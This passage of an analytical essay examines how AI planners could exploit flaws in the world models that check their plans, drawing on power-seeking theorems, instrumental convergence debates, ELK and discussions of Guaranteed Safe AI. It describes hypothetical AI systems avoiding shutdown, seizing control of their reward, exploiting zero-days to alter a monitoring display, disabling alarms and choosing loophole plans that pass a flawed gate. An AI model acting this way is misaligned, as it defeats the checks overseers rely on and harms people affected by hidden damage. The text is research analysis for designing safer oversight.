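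Let e(x) be the real emissions of plan x, and let V(c) be the highest profit available to plans with e(x) ≤ c. The shadow price λ is the slope of V at the current limit. If the checking model understates the emissions of x by H(x), the gate tests whether e(x) − H(x) ≤ c, or equivalently whether e(x) ≤ c + H(x). Hidden emissions of H therefore loosen the limit by H, which can add about λH to profit.

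If the model understates one process's emissions by 10 units, a plan that uses the process can emit 110 units while the model predicts 100. The extra production earns about £50,000, so a planner that ranks the plans that pass the model's check by profit will favour such plans.

The £50,000 is approximate, because a shadow price usually falls as the limit rises. If it fell steadily to £4,000 as emissions rose to 110, the gain would be £45,000. The planner would still avoid the process if it cost £60,000 more to run than the alternatives.

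How much the gain matters also depends on how the planner searches. For a planner that picks from a sample, it depends on how much profits vary among passing plans. If the standard deviation is £25,000, the gain is two standard deviations, which in the earlier example made loophole plans 3% of the very best plans instead of one in a million. If the standard deviation is £500,000, the gain will hardly affect the planner's choice. But a planner that calculates the exact optimum will use the flawed process even if doing so adds only £1 of profit.

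This can happen even if the model's errors are unbiased. Suppose it underestimates emissions by 10 units for half of the processes and overestimates them by 10 for the other half. The planner will favour the underestimated processes, which seem to leave room for more production, so real emissions will exceed the forecast. This resembles the optimizer's curse, but the planner isn't maximising a safety score, and its profit forecasts may be exactly right.

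Optimisation software often reports shadow prices with its solution. Engineers can use them to see which limits a planner would gain most from evading, and check those parts of the model first. They could also lower the emissions limit to 90 to allow for errors of up to 10 units, but a stricter limit usually has a higher shadow price. If the model understates another process's emissions by 30 units, the planner now has more to gain from using that process.

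### Goals that help with other goals

People need to know the planner's goal to calculate a shadow price. If they don't know it, they can still ask which limits would bind under most goals.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that many goals lead to similar behaviour. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, protecting their goals from modification, avoiding damage and acquiring resources. A later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), explains that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow better outcomes. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible could play more games with more hardware, and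 could not win any more games if someone switched it off.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in general form as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He also held that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so people couldn't count on its intelligence to make it benevolent.

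Safety specifications often restrict the things on Bostrom's list. They may limit a plan's spending and computing power, or require that staff can stop the plan at any time. If a checking model underestimates how much computing power a plan will obtain, the plan could break the specification undetected while helping the planner achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.

In 2025, Bengio and co-authors applied similar reasoning to systems trained to maximise reward. Such a system could secure a high reward by taking control of whatever issues the reward, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back. If the reward depends on the gate's approval, the system would benefit from an error in the world model about who can alter the gate's computers, even if its assigned task were harmless.

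### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of part of this argument. The agent in the paper moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, which maximises total reward, with any reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, while one with γ = 0 considers only the next state.

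They define the *power* of a state as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get after leaving it, averaged over a range of reward functions. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of the two.

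The theorems concern which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions, in a special sense of "most". An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states favour it as favour the alternative.

For example, suppose a very patient agent can end up permanently in shutdown or in one of three working states, each with a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 1,000 working states, shutdown would be best in only 1 in 1,001 arrangements.

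The general proof swaps rewards between states. If an arrangement of rewards makes shutdown the best state, swapping shutdown's reward with a working state's makes the working state best. Repeating the swap restores the original arrangement, so no two arrangements lead to the same result. At least as many arrangements therefore favour working as favour shutdown. The same reasoning applies to larger sets of options. Under some further conditions, if one action leads to more options than another, and those options include a relabelled copy of the other's, the first action tends to be optimal.

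Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the rules of movement stay the same but the scoring varies, a patient agent tends to avoid dying immediately, because death leads to one final state while survival gives access to thousands of others.

The proofs assume a finite, fully observable environment and an exactly optimal policy. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks meet neither condition, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The results also depend heavily on the agent's patience. In their main example, with independent and identically distributed rewards, a fully impatient agent (γ = 0) is as likely to enter a room with few options as a room with more.

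### What the theorem implies about a particular planner

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the fears people base on them. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Likewise, an agent that seeks power in Turner's sense might only be putting itself in the best position to save whales.

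Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this kind of objection. They point out that a country can seek power without destroying its rivals, perhaps because it cares somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. They consider it an open question how strong instrumental convergence arguments are.

This objection is much weaker when applied to a gate. A plan that secretly takes 20% more computing power than the specification permits is a loophole plan, even if it disempowers no one. If a strong planner is choosing among many passing plans, a moderate interest in resources is enough to lead it to a loophole plan.

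Another of Thorstad's objections applies fully to a gate. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the values would make robbery attractive to him, but he couldn't easily have grown up that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, developers choose an AI's training data and rewards deliberately, so its goals aren't a random rearrangement. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

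Thorstad also shows that the results depend on how people count states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move around freely but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that agents tend to enter it. If real agents would do so, people could easily neutralise them. If they wouldn't, because they regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, then the number of states isn't a good guide to their behaviour, and we can't use it to infer that they would avoid shutdown.

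These criticisms affect the counting argument more than Omohundro's. His chess robot needs hardware because of what it is trying to do, not because most rearrangements of its goal would favour hardware. People who set a planner a task can likewise ask whether extra resources would help with that task and whether a limit stops the planner from obtaining them. The counting argument would be most useful if a planner had acquired a goal nobody knew about, but then the argument's conclusions would depend on which goals training tends to produce.

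### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by giving an agent random desires. He first distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

In Gallow's model, each way the world could turn out receives a random level of desirability. The levels are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall a given amount above or below it. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected desirability. Random desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts. With more acts or a sequence of decisions, he finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or allow more choices later.

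The preference for later choices agrees with the theorem about options. If an agent with random desires can take one of ten prizes, offered on successive days, the chance that it takes the first is one in ten, because it must prefer that prize to the other nine. But the preference for later choices can conflict with survival. If the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again, random desires will usually favour roulette. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement.

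Some philosophers object to other parts of Bostrom's thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

Gallow's results show that one can't derive a desire for resources from rationality alone. But he models an agent with random desires, so how much it likes one outcome is unrelated to how much it would like a similar one. A factory planner that prefers a profit of £1 million to £900,000, by contrast, will almost certainly prefer £1.1 million to both, and this regularity makes money useful to it. So we can't infer much from his results about planners that people have given ordinary tasks. Gallow himself concludes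 that researchers need to investigate what desires future AI systems are likely to have.

### Which loopholes the argument reaches

Even if instrumental convergence is true, it makes only some model errors attractive:

| Error in the checking model | Planners that benefit |
|---|---|
| Underestimates the money or computing power a plan obtains | Those with most long-term goals |
| Wrongly predicts that staff can always stop a plan | Those with goals that staff might interrupt |
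| Understates the emissions of a cheap process | Those whose production the emissions limit restricts |
| Misses a toxin that has no effect on cost or output | Few, and only by coincidence |

The toxin may be the most harmful item on the list, but nothing in the planner's search favours plans that produce it, so such plans should turn up at about the base rate. This changes if avoiding the toxin costs money. If a safe version of the process needs an expensive filter, and the model wrongly predicts that the process is safe without one, the search will favour plans that leave the filter out.

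The link can also appear later. Suppose the factory releases 2 units of another pollutant, and the limit is 40. The factory is well below the limit, so the planner gains nothing if the model underestimates this pollutant by 10 units. If the factory then expands until it reaches the limit, the planner gains from the same error.

The difference between widely useful errors and specific ones also matters when people use several planners as a safeguard. They might ask planners with different goals to rate every plan that passes the world model's check, and carry out only the plans that all of them rate highly. This would filter out many plans that exploit an error useful for just one goal, but it would do little against plans that obtain extra resources all the planners could use.

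### Short tasks and deadlines

Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its mind or hoard materials, because that would delay the delivery. Gathering resources takes time and effort, and is worthwhile only if the agent makes up for both before the task ends.

Suppose a planner can stop its other work for three hours to set up an extra server, and then work twice as fast. If people score it on its output over four hours, the server reduces that output from four hours' worth of work to two. The planner breaks even at six hours. Over 100 hours, the server raises output from 100 hours' worth to 194.

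Dalrymple has proposed time-bounded objectives, which count only what happens before a fixed date. A planner with such an objective gains nothing by running after that date or by acquiring resources too late to use them. It may still have a reason to resist shutdown before then if shutdown would leave the task unfinished.

A deadline alone may not be enough. If the planner maximises the probability of delivering the milk, a second van might raise it from 99% to 99.9%, and a third might raise it further. As resources become cheaper, such precautions become worthwhile even for a small task. People could remove this incentive by giving full credit for any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. They would also need some assurance that the planner's real goal has the same limits as the one they gave it.

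Short tasks can also make ordinary safety limits a greater obstacle to the goal. The milk driver has no use for a bigger fleet, but a speed limit slows down a driver who wants to arrive as soon as possible. If the checking model fails to predict that children will be crossing a certain road, it may approve a plan to speed down that road, and the planner will favour that plan because it is the fastest. Shortening a task therefore reduces the value of extra resources, but it may increase how much the planner gains by skipping any precaution that takes time.

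A time-bounded planner also has no incentive to prevent harm after its deadline. A factory planner rated on this year's profit, for example, scores higher if it skips maintenance that would prevent a leak next year. That plan would pass the check if the checking model underestimated corrosion. The safety specification therefore has to cover a longer period than the objective, and the model has to be accurate over that period.

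### Harms that also ruin the goal

The goal can also give the planner its own reason to avoid a loophole, if the planner foresees the consequences. An explosion, for example, would destroy the factory and its future profits.

This protection works only when the planner's own expected loss exceeds what it gains from the loophole. Suppose a loophole plan saves £50,000, and an explosion would cost the planner £100 million. If the true chance of an explosion is one in 1,000, the expected loss is £100,000 and the planner rejects the plan. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is £10,000 and the planner accepts it. But the specification might allow a risk of no more than one in 100,000, perhaps because the explosion would also kill people nearby, whose deaths the planner's goal doesn't count.

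A planner that values those people's lives would have another reason to reject the plan. Thorstad thinks capable systems may well have such values, since language models already show considerable moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's refusal of an obviously harmful proposal is weak evidence about how a planner would choose between two certified plans when the slightly more profitable one does harm that is hard to see.

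The planner ranks plans by predicted profit, so a threat to its profits deters it only if it also foresees the harm. If it takes its forecasts from the checking model, and that model predicts no explosion, the planner will expect to save £50,000 and lose nothing. A planner with better information would avoid this explosion, but it could also recognise loopholes that harm only other people.

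## When the planner knows more than the checking model

How a planner can use an error in the checking model depends on whether it knows about the error. A planner is *model-bound* if everything it knows about the effects of its plans comes from the checking model, and *informed* if it also knows things about reality that the model lacks. Most real planners would probably be informed about some subjects and model-bound about others.

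A model-bound planner can't aim at a real effect that the model leaves out. Suppose a factory's checking model predicts the same output, cost and emissions for 1,000 plans. One of them sends waste through an old drain that isn't in the model. This pollutes a river and saves the factory money. A model-bound planner rates all 1,000 plans equally, so it picks the drain plan about one time in 1,000, unless its tie-breaking method happens to favour that plan. An informed planner that maximises profit picks it every time. Knowing about the drain makes the plan 1,000 times as likely, or about 10 bits of selection strength.

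A planner limited to the checking model can still pursue gains that exist only in that model. For example, if the learned chess rules omit *en passant*, a planner set to prefer quick wins can favour policies that look fast only because of the omission. A planner that knew the real rules and aimed to win would anticipate the capture and usually play something else.

### When knowledge makes a planner safer

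Extra knowledge helps a planner avoid the checking model's errors when they would hurt the planner's goal and exploit them when they would help it. The table shows this for a factory planner whose only goal is to maximise profit.

| | The error's real effect helps the goal | The error's real effect hurts the goal | The error's real effect doesn't matter to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-bound planner | Sends waste down the unmapped drain only by chance | Runs a boiler at a pressure that will burst it, because the model predicts more output and no burst | Picks a toxic paint only by chance |
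| Informed planner | Sends waste down the drain to save money | Keeps the boiler at a lower pressure | Picks the toxic paint only by chance |

Whether knowledge makes the planner safer depends on how common each kind of error is. Suppose a model-bound planner makes a mistake like the boiler in 1% of its decisions and accidentally chooses something like the drain in another 0.1%, so 1.1% of its decisions do hidden harm. An informed planner avoids mistakes like the boiler but chooses options like the drain whenever the gate will pass them. It is safer only if such options come up in fewer than 1.1% of decisions.

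Over time, the errors left in the model will probably be disproportionately those that an informed planner would want to use. Engineers will correct an error that leads to a burst boiler, because the burst stops production, but an error about a drain may go unnoticed for years.

Keeping a planner ignorant makes sense only if people distrust its goal. A planner that knew about the drain and cared about the river would avoid both the drain and the toxic paint, so it would be safer than any planner limited to the information in the checking model.

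### Plans that the model can't tell apart

If the checking model predicts the same effects for a safe plan and a harmful one, the gate must pass both or refuse both.

Suppose the safety specification judges plans only by their predicted effects, and model m predicts the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, for plans x and y. Then ψ(x, m) = ψ(y, m), so at any threshold both plans pass or both fail. The same holds for a credal set if every model in it predicts the same effects for both plans, because their worst cases are then equal. People could add a model under which both plans are harmful, but the verifier would then refuse both, even if one of them is safe.

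Whether to pass or refuse a group of plans that the model can't tell apart depends on the planner. Imagine a group of 10,000 possible changes to a computer program, one of which would disable an alarm. If the planner picks blindly, the risk is one in 10,000, so people who accept a risk of one in 1,000 can pass the whole group. If the planner knows which change disables the alarm and disabling it serves the planner's goal, passing the group means losing the alarm, while refusing it blocks 9,999 harmless changes. Testing the model on randomly chosen changes would reveal little of the problem, because a model that passes the whole group would judge 99.99% of them correctly.

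People can avoid this dilemma by adding the missing distinction to the model, but they must first know what it is. Otherwise, they can restrict the planner to plans that the model distinguishes from every harmful plan.

### Code that exploits an unknown flaw

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, gave a practical example in a comment on Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the Open Agency Architecture. He wants a screen that shows which Python program is running on his computer. An AI could defeat even this modest requirement by submitting code that exploits a *zero-day*, a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about, to change what the screen displays.

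The checking model has to distinguish this code from ordinary code. Roger asked whether the model would have to include every zero-day, or whether people would have to formally verify all the computer's software and hardware. He argued that if verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, that would count against Dalrymple's belief that the whole project would be cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. He saw one other possibility, a conservative model that quickly returns "maybe a zero-day" when an AI does anything the model doesn't explicitly cover.

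Another commenter thought this was closer to the idea. The verifier would reject an action whenever the model couldn't rule out an exploit with high confidence, and training would penalise the AI for proposing it, so the AI would learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. But people also want the AI to do useful work, and the commenter thought it was an open question how much they could ask for. Penalising the AI in training also violates an assumption of Dalrymple's argument for filters, which is that nobody trains the planner on the gate's verdicts.

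The exchange led Roger to distinguish between bounding how bad a *state* is and bounding how bad an *action* is in a given state. He had assumed that the guarantee would bound states. A computer with a zero-day might be in a catastrophically bad state if nothing constrains what the AI does next, so people would have to prove that the code contains no such flaw. If the guarantee bounds actions, they only have to show that the action is very unlikely to trigger a flaw. For example, a program that adds up a column of numbers and never touches the network can't trigger a flaw in the network software, and the verifier can establish this without identifying any such flaw.

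Bounds on actions use an easily checked feature, such as which functions a program calls, to separate a group of safe plans from the dangerous ones. They help little with safe programs that need the network, because those still look like the harmful ones. The feature can also mislead. Rowhammer flips bits through ordinary memory access, so a model that covers only the software might approve a program that seems only to read numbers.

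Roger agreed that bounds on actions seem easier to get. But in 2023 he doubted that any foreseeable formal method could prove that useful interactions with a codebase are safe, with an error rate low enough for training an AI. AI systems have since become much better at formal proofs. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects should give some evidence about how far this reduces the cost of verified software and hardware, but verification will still require a correct model of the machine.

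### Does the model have to be as capable as the planner?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered Roger's example in a discussion of the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. He thought it very unlikely that people could build a world model that was both interpretable and as good at prediction as the AI, even with vast amounts of AI labour. He also thought making the model conservative wouldn't help much, because people could never run any code if the model couldn't distinguish zero-days from safe code. Distinguishing them probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

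Skalse replied that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only "within the range of outputs that the AI system may produce". Engineers can already show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the climate, or that a cryptographic protocol is unbreakable under certain assumptions without predicting how its users will behave. Proving that an AI will never tamper with a particular sensor might likewise require only a fairly simple model.

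He also pointed out that people can be confident about part of a situation even when they are very unsure of the whole. If someone picks a building on earth at random, the chance that it has any particular floor plan may be less than one in a million, but it almost certainly has a door and a roof. Similarly, a model could contain a huge number of theories about how a plan might unfold, and nearly all of them might predict that the plan won't disable the sensor.

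Greenblatt objected that almost anything in the world might affect the variables in the specification. He compared Skalse's proposal to building a language model that only has to predict scientific papers in lower case. He thought this would be just as hard as predicting text in general, even though the task sounds narrower.

He accepted that narrow checks can improve safety. But ordinary tools already perform many of them, so he wanted to know whether a world model would let people check anything important that those tools can't. He couldn't imagine a plausible case where it would, unless the model was itself very capable. He thought an interpretable model only as clever as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be no use.

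Skalse answered with the example of drug toxicity. People could use a detailed model of the human body to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, which nobody can do at present. They could also use it to prove interesting safety properties of an AI that develops drugs, even if the AI had a lot of knowledge that the model didn't cover. He said GPT-3's abilities are wide but shallow, while a checking model mostly needs abilities that are narrow but deep.

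The drug example shows that the model needn't match the planner's overall capability. If the planner can only propose molecules, and the specification concerns only their toxicity, its knowledge of finance or software gives it no advantage over the checker, though its knowledge of the liver might. Suppose the planner has worked out that the liver turns a certain family of compounds into a poison, and the model lacks that reaction. The planner could then choose compounds from that family if they served its goal. The model therefore needs to contain at least as much knowledge as the planner has about whatever connects the permitted outputs to the forbidden outcomes, or else use sound bounds to account for what it lacks.

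Greenblatt's argument is stronger for code, because a program can affect almost anything a computer controls, in ways nobody would think to list. It is weaker when people can restrict what the planner does. In the comments under Skalse's announcement of the paper, Dalrymple suggested robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that speak to people only through a highly structured script. He thought people could probably specify such a task without paralysing the system. A later review under Kolly and Segerie's post was more pessimistic about physical work. The reviewer found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory, and considered this about the least that people would need from useful AI. Skalse conceded that some complex safety properties would probably require a very smart model,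 so much of the disagreement is about how many valuable tasks don't involve such properties.

Even a model built on the right theory may be too slow to match the planner. Another commenter under the same post, who had spent years simulating quantum chemistry, objected to the idea that the model "only" needs to cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it. Simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and such simulations still can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. People would want a superintelligent planner partly because it might find patterns that let it skip this work. If it designed a tiny machine relying on a weak force that the usual approximations handle badly, the checker would have to do the calculation the planner had skipped.

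This is the reverse of proofs, which are much easier to check than to find. One reply was that a superintelligent system would also have to develop a specialised tool to find the patterns, as researchers developed AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. People might then be able to use the same tool in the checking model. But the tool would be learned, with errors that nobody had mapped, and the planner might know it better than people did.

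### Making the model the planner's only source of information

In Dalrymple's original sketch, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the formal world model is also "the sole source of information" for the optimiser that searches for a policy. If people could arrange this, the planner would be model-bound, with no way to know about a drain or a zero-day that the model left out, and it could use one only by chance.

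The arrangement wouldn't prevent mistakes like the one with the boiler, and might cause more of them, because the optimiser would have no better information with which to correct the model's overly optimistic predictions. It therefore protects against strategic selection but not against goal-driven selection. Dalrymple mentions the arrangement while explaining why the optimiser wouldn't tamper with physical sensors. He says that checking the policy against the entire world model already rules out such tampering, which is true of any tampering the model represents.

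The design also conflicts with the way people now build capable AI. A pretrained language model has learned a great deal about the world before anyone shows it a checking model. The video game *Super Mario Bros.* is a simple example, and Kolly and Segerie suggested a Super Mario world as an early prototype of Dalrymple's scheme. Players have found a way to move Mario through a wall that should be solid. If the formal model treats every wall as solid, an optimiser trained only inside that model has no reason to try the trick, because it doesn't work there. But a language model may have been trained on players' guides that describe the trick, and could propose moves that leave Mario beside the wall in the formal model but take him through it in the real game.

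ARIA's programme now relies on frontier models instead of specialised AI, and frontier models are pretrained on much of what people have written. DeepMind's MuZero is a precedent for the opposite approach. It learned Go from its own play, without studying human games, and Dalrymple remarked that it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. But a factory planner trained from nothing inside a formal model would have to rediscover a lot of engineering, and Dalrymple thinks engineering is where we most need ingenuity that works much faster than a human's.

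A compromise would be to let a language model speed up the search without affecting its result. If an optimiser finds the exact best policy under the formal model, and breaks ties by a rule that people fixed beforehand, bad suggestions from the language model can slow the search but can't change the answer. But large searches usually stop at a policy that is good enough before they finish, so the order of the suggestions matters. If 1,000 plans score equally under the formal model, the language model can determine which one is chosen by suggesting the drain first, even if the optimiser has no information about drains.

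The planner might also learn from the results of its earlier plans. If engineers tell it that output was lower than predicted, it can correct its mistakes about boilers. If they tell it that disposal costs were lower than predicted whenever waste went through the north building, it may infer that there is a drain. Without this feedback, it won't learn about the drain, but it will keep making mistakes about boilers.

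### Deducing reality from the model's gaps

A planner with no outside information might still work out that the model is wrong. Dalrymple allowed for this when he discussed how people would assemble existing science into a formal model. He expected to have to patch some holes that an AI could exploit by reasoning that, if this is the best theory people have, the real dynamics must be different in a particular way. His intuition was that there aren't many such holes, because he thought known data mostly leave the unknown parts of physics undetermined, even for a reasoner with vast computing power.

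Late nineteenth-century physics illustrates both halves of his view. Classical theory implied that a hot oven should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. A planner with only that theory could have deduced that the theory was wrong there, but it would have had much more trouble deducing the correct formula, which Max Planck found in 1900 with the help of new measurements.

Dalrymple was talking about fundamental science, and his intuition seems less safe for models that people learn from data or simplify by hand. The chess network, for example, allows *en passant* nearly everywhere but forbids it in a few kinds of position. A planner that prefers simple explanations could guess that these exceptions are mistakes, because the rule is simpler without them, and so infer the true rule as well as the error. Similarly, if a building plan shows a waste pipe stopping at a blank wall, a reader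 can infer that the plan leaves out a drain. People can't easily hide such clues from the planner, because they would have to find them first, and they could then correct the model.

Making the model sound would remove most of the danger in these deductions, because the planner can't cause harm by exploiting an error that only makes the gate too strict. The planner can also see from a credal set where people are uncertain. This is harmless if the set covers the truth there, but the planner may learn more from the places where the set is suspiciously narrow.

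### Eliciting latent knowledge

People could try to put the planner's knowledge into the checking model instead of keeping the planner ignorant. The problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer, is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described it in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI might know that the diamond is gone because it predicted the tampering, while the people who train it see only the camera's picture.

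Suppose people train the AI to answer questions about the diamond and reward the answers that look correct to them. The AI could learn to say what it knows or what a person watching the camera would believe. Both behaviors give the same answers in every case people can judge, so the training can't distinguish between them, just as a gate can't distinguish between two plans with the same predicted effects.

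Greenblatt thinks this is nearly all the difficulty of Guaranteed Safe AI. He thinks people are fine once they have a good predictive model, access to the variables inside it, and a definition of harm in terms of those variables. He doubts they would even need the formal definition for most plans, because they could judge many of the variables themselves.

Skalse partly agreed. If developers train a black-box model to predict raw sensory data and then try to extract the important variables from it, he said, they would probably have to solve ELK or interpretability, and he wasn't optimistic. But he thought they could instead train a model to predict the variables in the definition of harm directly, or people and language models could write an interpretable model together. Greenblatt responded that a directly trained model might generalise badly from the cases people can label to those they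 can't. He would also count an interpretable model with the right variables as a solution to ELK, so in his view Skalse's second option assumes the hard part is already solved.

Skalse had in mind a narrower use, where developers have access to the variables during training and prove safety only within the range of the training data. This answers the worry about generalisation on average, but an informed planner that wanted to cause harm could still look for exceptions within that range.

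Experiments on ELK have had some success in artificial settings. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to recover the right answers. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false, the best method closed 89% of the gap between the prompts with errors and those without. On questions harder than those used to train the classifier, it closed 75%. So the models often represented the truth internally when their answers were false. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the correct answers. A checker of a superhuman planner's designs might have neither advantage.

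Yoshua Bengio has since proposed training AI to model what is true, instead of predicting what a person would say or producing answers that people rate highly. The resulting system would have no goals of its own, and would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and a separate part that answers questions. Bengio has been developing mathematical proofs to support the idea. If this training worked at the scale of frontier models, it could produce a checking model that knew roughly as much as the planner.

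Greenblatt was sceptical of an earlier version of Bengio's agenda, which relied on considering many hypotheses at once. Bengio's approach was supposed to make AI more reliable in unfamiliar situations, but Greenblatt was more worried about a model that understands the situation but doesn't report what it knows.

Even a truthful and knowledgeable checker depends on what people ask it. If the factory's specification limits only emissions from the chimneys, the checker can answer every question accurately and the waste will still go down the drain. Limiting pollution in the river instead would require the checker to use what it knows about drains, even if nobody has thought of them.

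## Whether a planner looks for flaws in its evaluator

A planner can use any flaw it knows about in the model that checks its plans. It would be more dangerous if it also looked for flaws. Researchers have argued at length about whether capable planners would do this, but they mostly considered flaws in the planner's own standard for judging plans, with no separate checker.

### The planning module as the adversary

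The fullest exchange is in a LessWrong thread, *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?* Its author understood that ChatGPT had to withstand attack because some of its 100 million users were trying to break it. But they couldn't see what would attack a more powerful system's safety properties if no user was hostile. In their view, if the system itself wanted to break those properties, its designers must already have made a serious mistake elsewhere.

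Two commenters debated this at length, one a proponent of adversarial robustness and the other a sceptic. The proponent answered that the attack comes from the system's planning module. Many AI agents have a value function, which scores outcomes, and a planning module, which searches for actions that lead to high scores. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The value function has flaws, so it gives some bad outcomes high scores.
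2. Some of these bad outcomes score higher than any good one.
3. The planning module searches for whatever scores highest.
4. A good enough search will therefore find the bad outcomes, even though nobody intends any harm.

The proponent's example was an agent built from three networks. One proposes actions, one predicts their results, and one scores the results. The agent predicts the results of many sequences of actions and takes the one with the best score, whether or not that score is correct.

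Suppose people want such an agent to make diamonds, but its value function scores easily made fakes, which the proponent called liemonds, as highly as real ones. The agent can make far more liemonds than diamonds, so it fills the world with liemonds. It values the two equally, so it isn't deceiving itself, but the people who trained it don't get what they wanted.

Another commenter compared this to a tabletop game whose rules accidentally let players make a huge explosion from bread, garlic and a healing potion. The players use it to kill the final boss and ruin the game master's planned battles. They have nothing against the game master and are only playing well by the rules as written.

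The proponent exempted language models because they had no planning module and so needed protection only from their users. That exemption matters less now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to carry out long tasks.

### Why look for fakes?

The sceptic thought this argument singled out one direction of search without justification. An agent could put its effort into exploiting flaws in its value function, but it could also put it into many other things. The sceptic's case runs roughly as follows:

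1. An agent can consider only a tiny part of all possible plans, and its training determines which part.
2. Training rewarded it for getting diamonds, so it learned to think about things that lead to diamonds, such as geology.
3. Making liemonds takes different steps, so the agent won't make them by accident while trying to make diamonds.
4. Training never rewarded it for looking for gaps in its concept of a diamond.
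5. The agent therefore has no particular reason to discover liemonds, even though it would accept one if somebody offered it.

The sceptic gave the example of a person who wants diamonds and could be fooled by a fake from an apparently reputable jeweller. That person doesn't look for jewellers who might fool them. People also don't usually make plans by paying someone to write the most convincing plan possible, because they know it might fool them.

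The proponent replied that a capable agent must be able to think of things its training never covered. An agent that can plan to make money by opening a printing shop can also think of printing counterfeit notes. Similarly, a person who wants to save lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can simulate them later, although evolution never rewarded this. The sceptic accepted that a clever agent could think of such plans, but doubted that it would want to carry them out.

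The frozen heads example seems to partly support each view. The person isn't searching for a flaw in their own values, which fits the sceptic's view. But by pursuing their goal in a new way, they still arrive at an outcome that evolution didn't select for. An agent that compares many ways of achieving its goal might likewise arrive at liemonds without looking for flaws.

Whether a planner looks for flaws in its evaluator depends largely on whether its goal is a high score. The sceptic said the value function helps train the agent and guide its decisions, but that the agent's plans aim at things in the world, such as diamonds. The proponent thought a capable planning module would end up searching for high scores whatever its designers called it. They agreed that an imaginary agent that weighs every possible future by its score would need a value function without serious flaws. The sceptic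 considered that design unworkable, while the proponent thought efficient approximations to it were quite possible.

The sceptic also imagined a milder form of selection, taking 10,000 images from a model that generates faces and keeping the five that a flawed face detector rates highest. These would probably still be faces, because the generator rarely produces anything else. The proponent pointed out that choosing one image in 10,000 applies only about 13 bits of selection. If finding an image that fools the detector takes more bits than that, the method is safe, but a stronger search might not be.

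### New environments and continued training

The proponent was most worried about what happens when the agent leaves its training environment. During training, people notice when the agent makes one type of liemond and correct the value function. Later, the agent encounters the materials for another type, and any habits that kept it from making the first may not stop it from making the second. Even if training removes nearly all of the value function's flaws, an optimiser that is good at finding flaws will still find one of those that remain.

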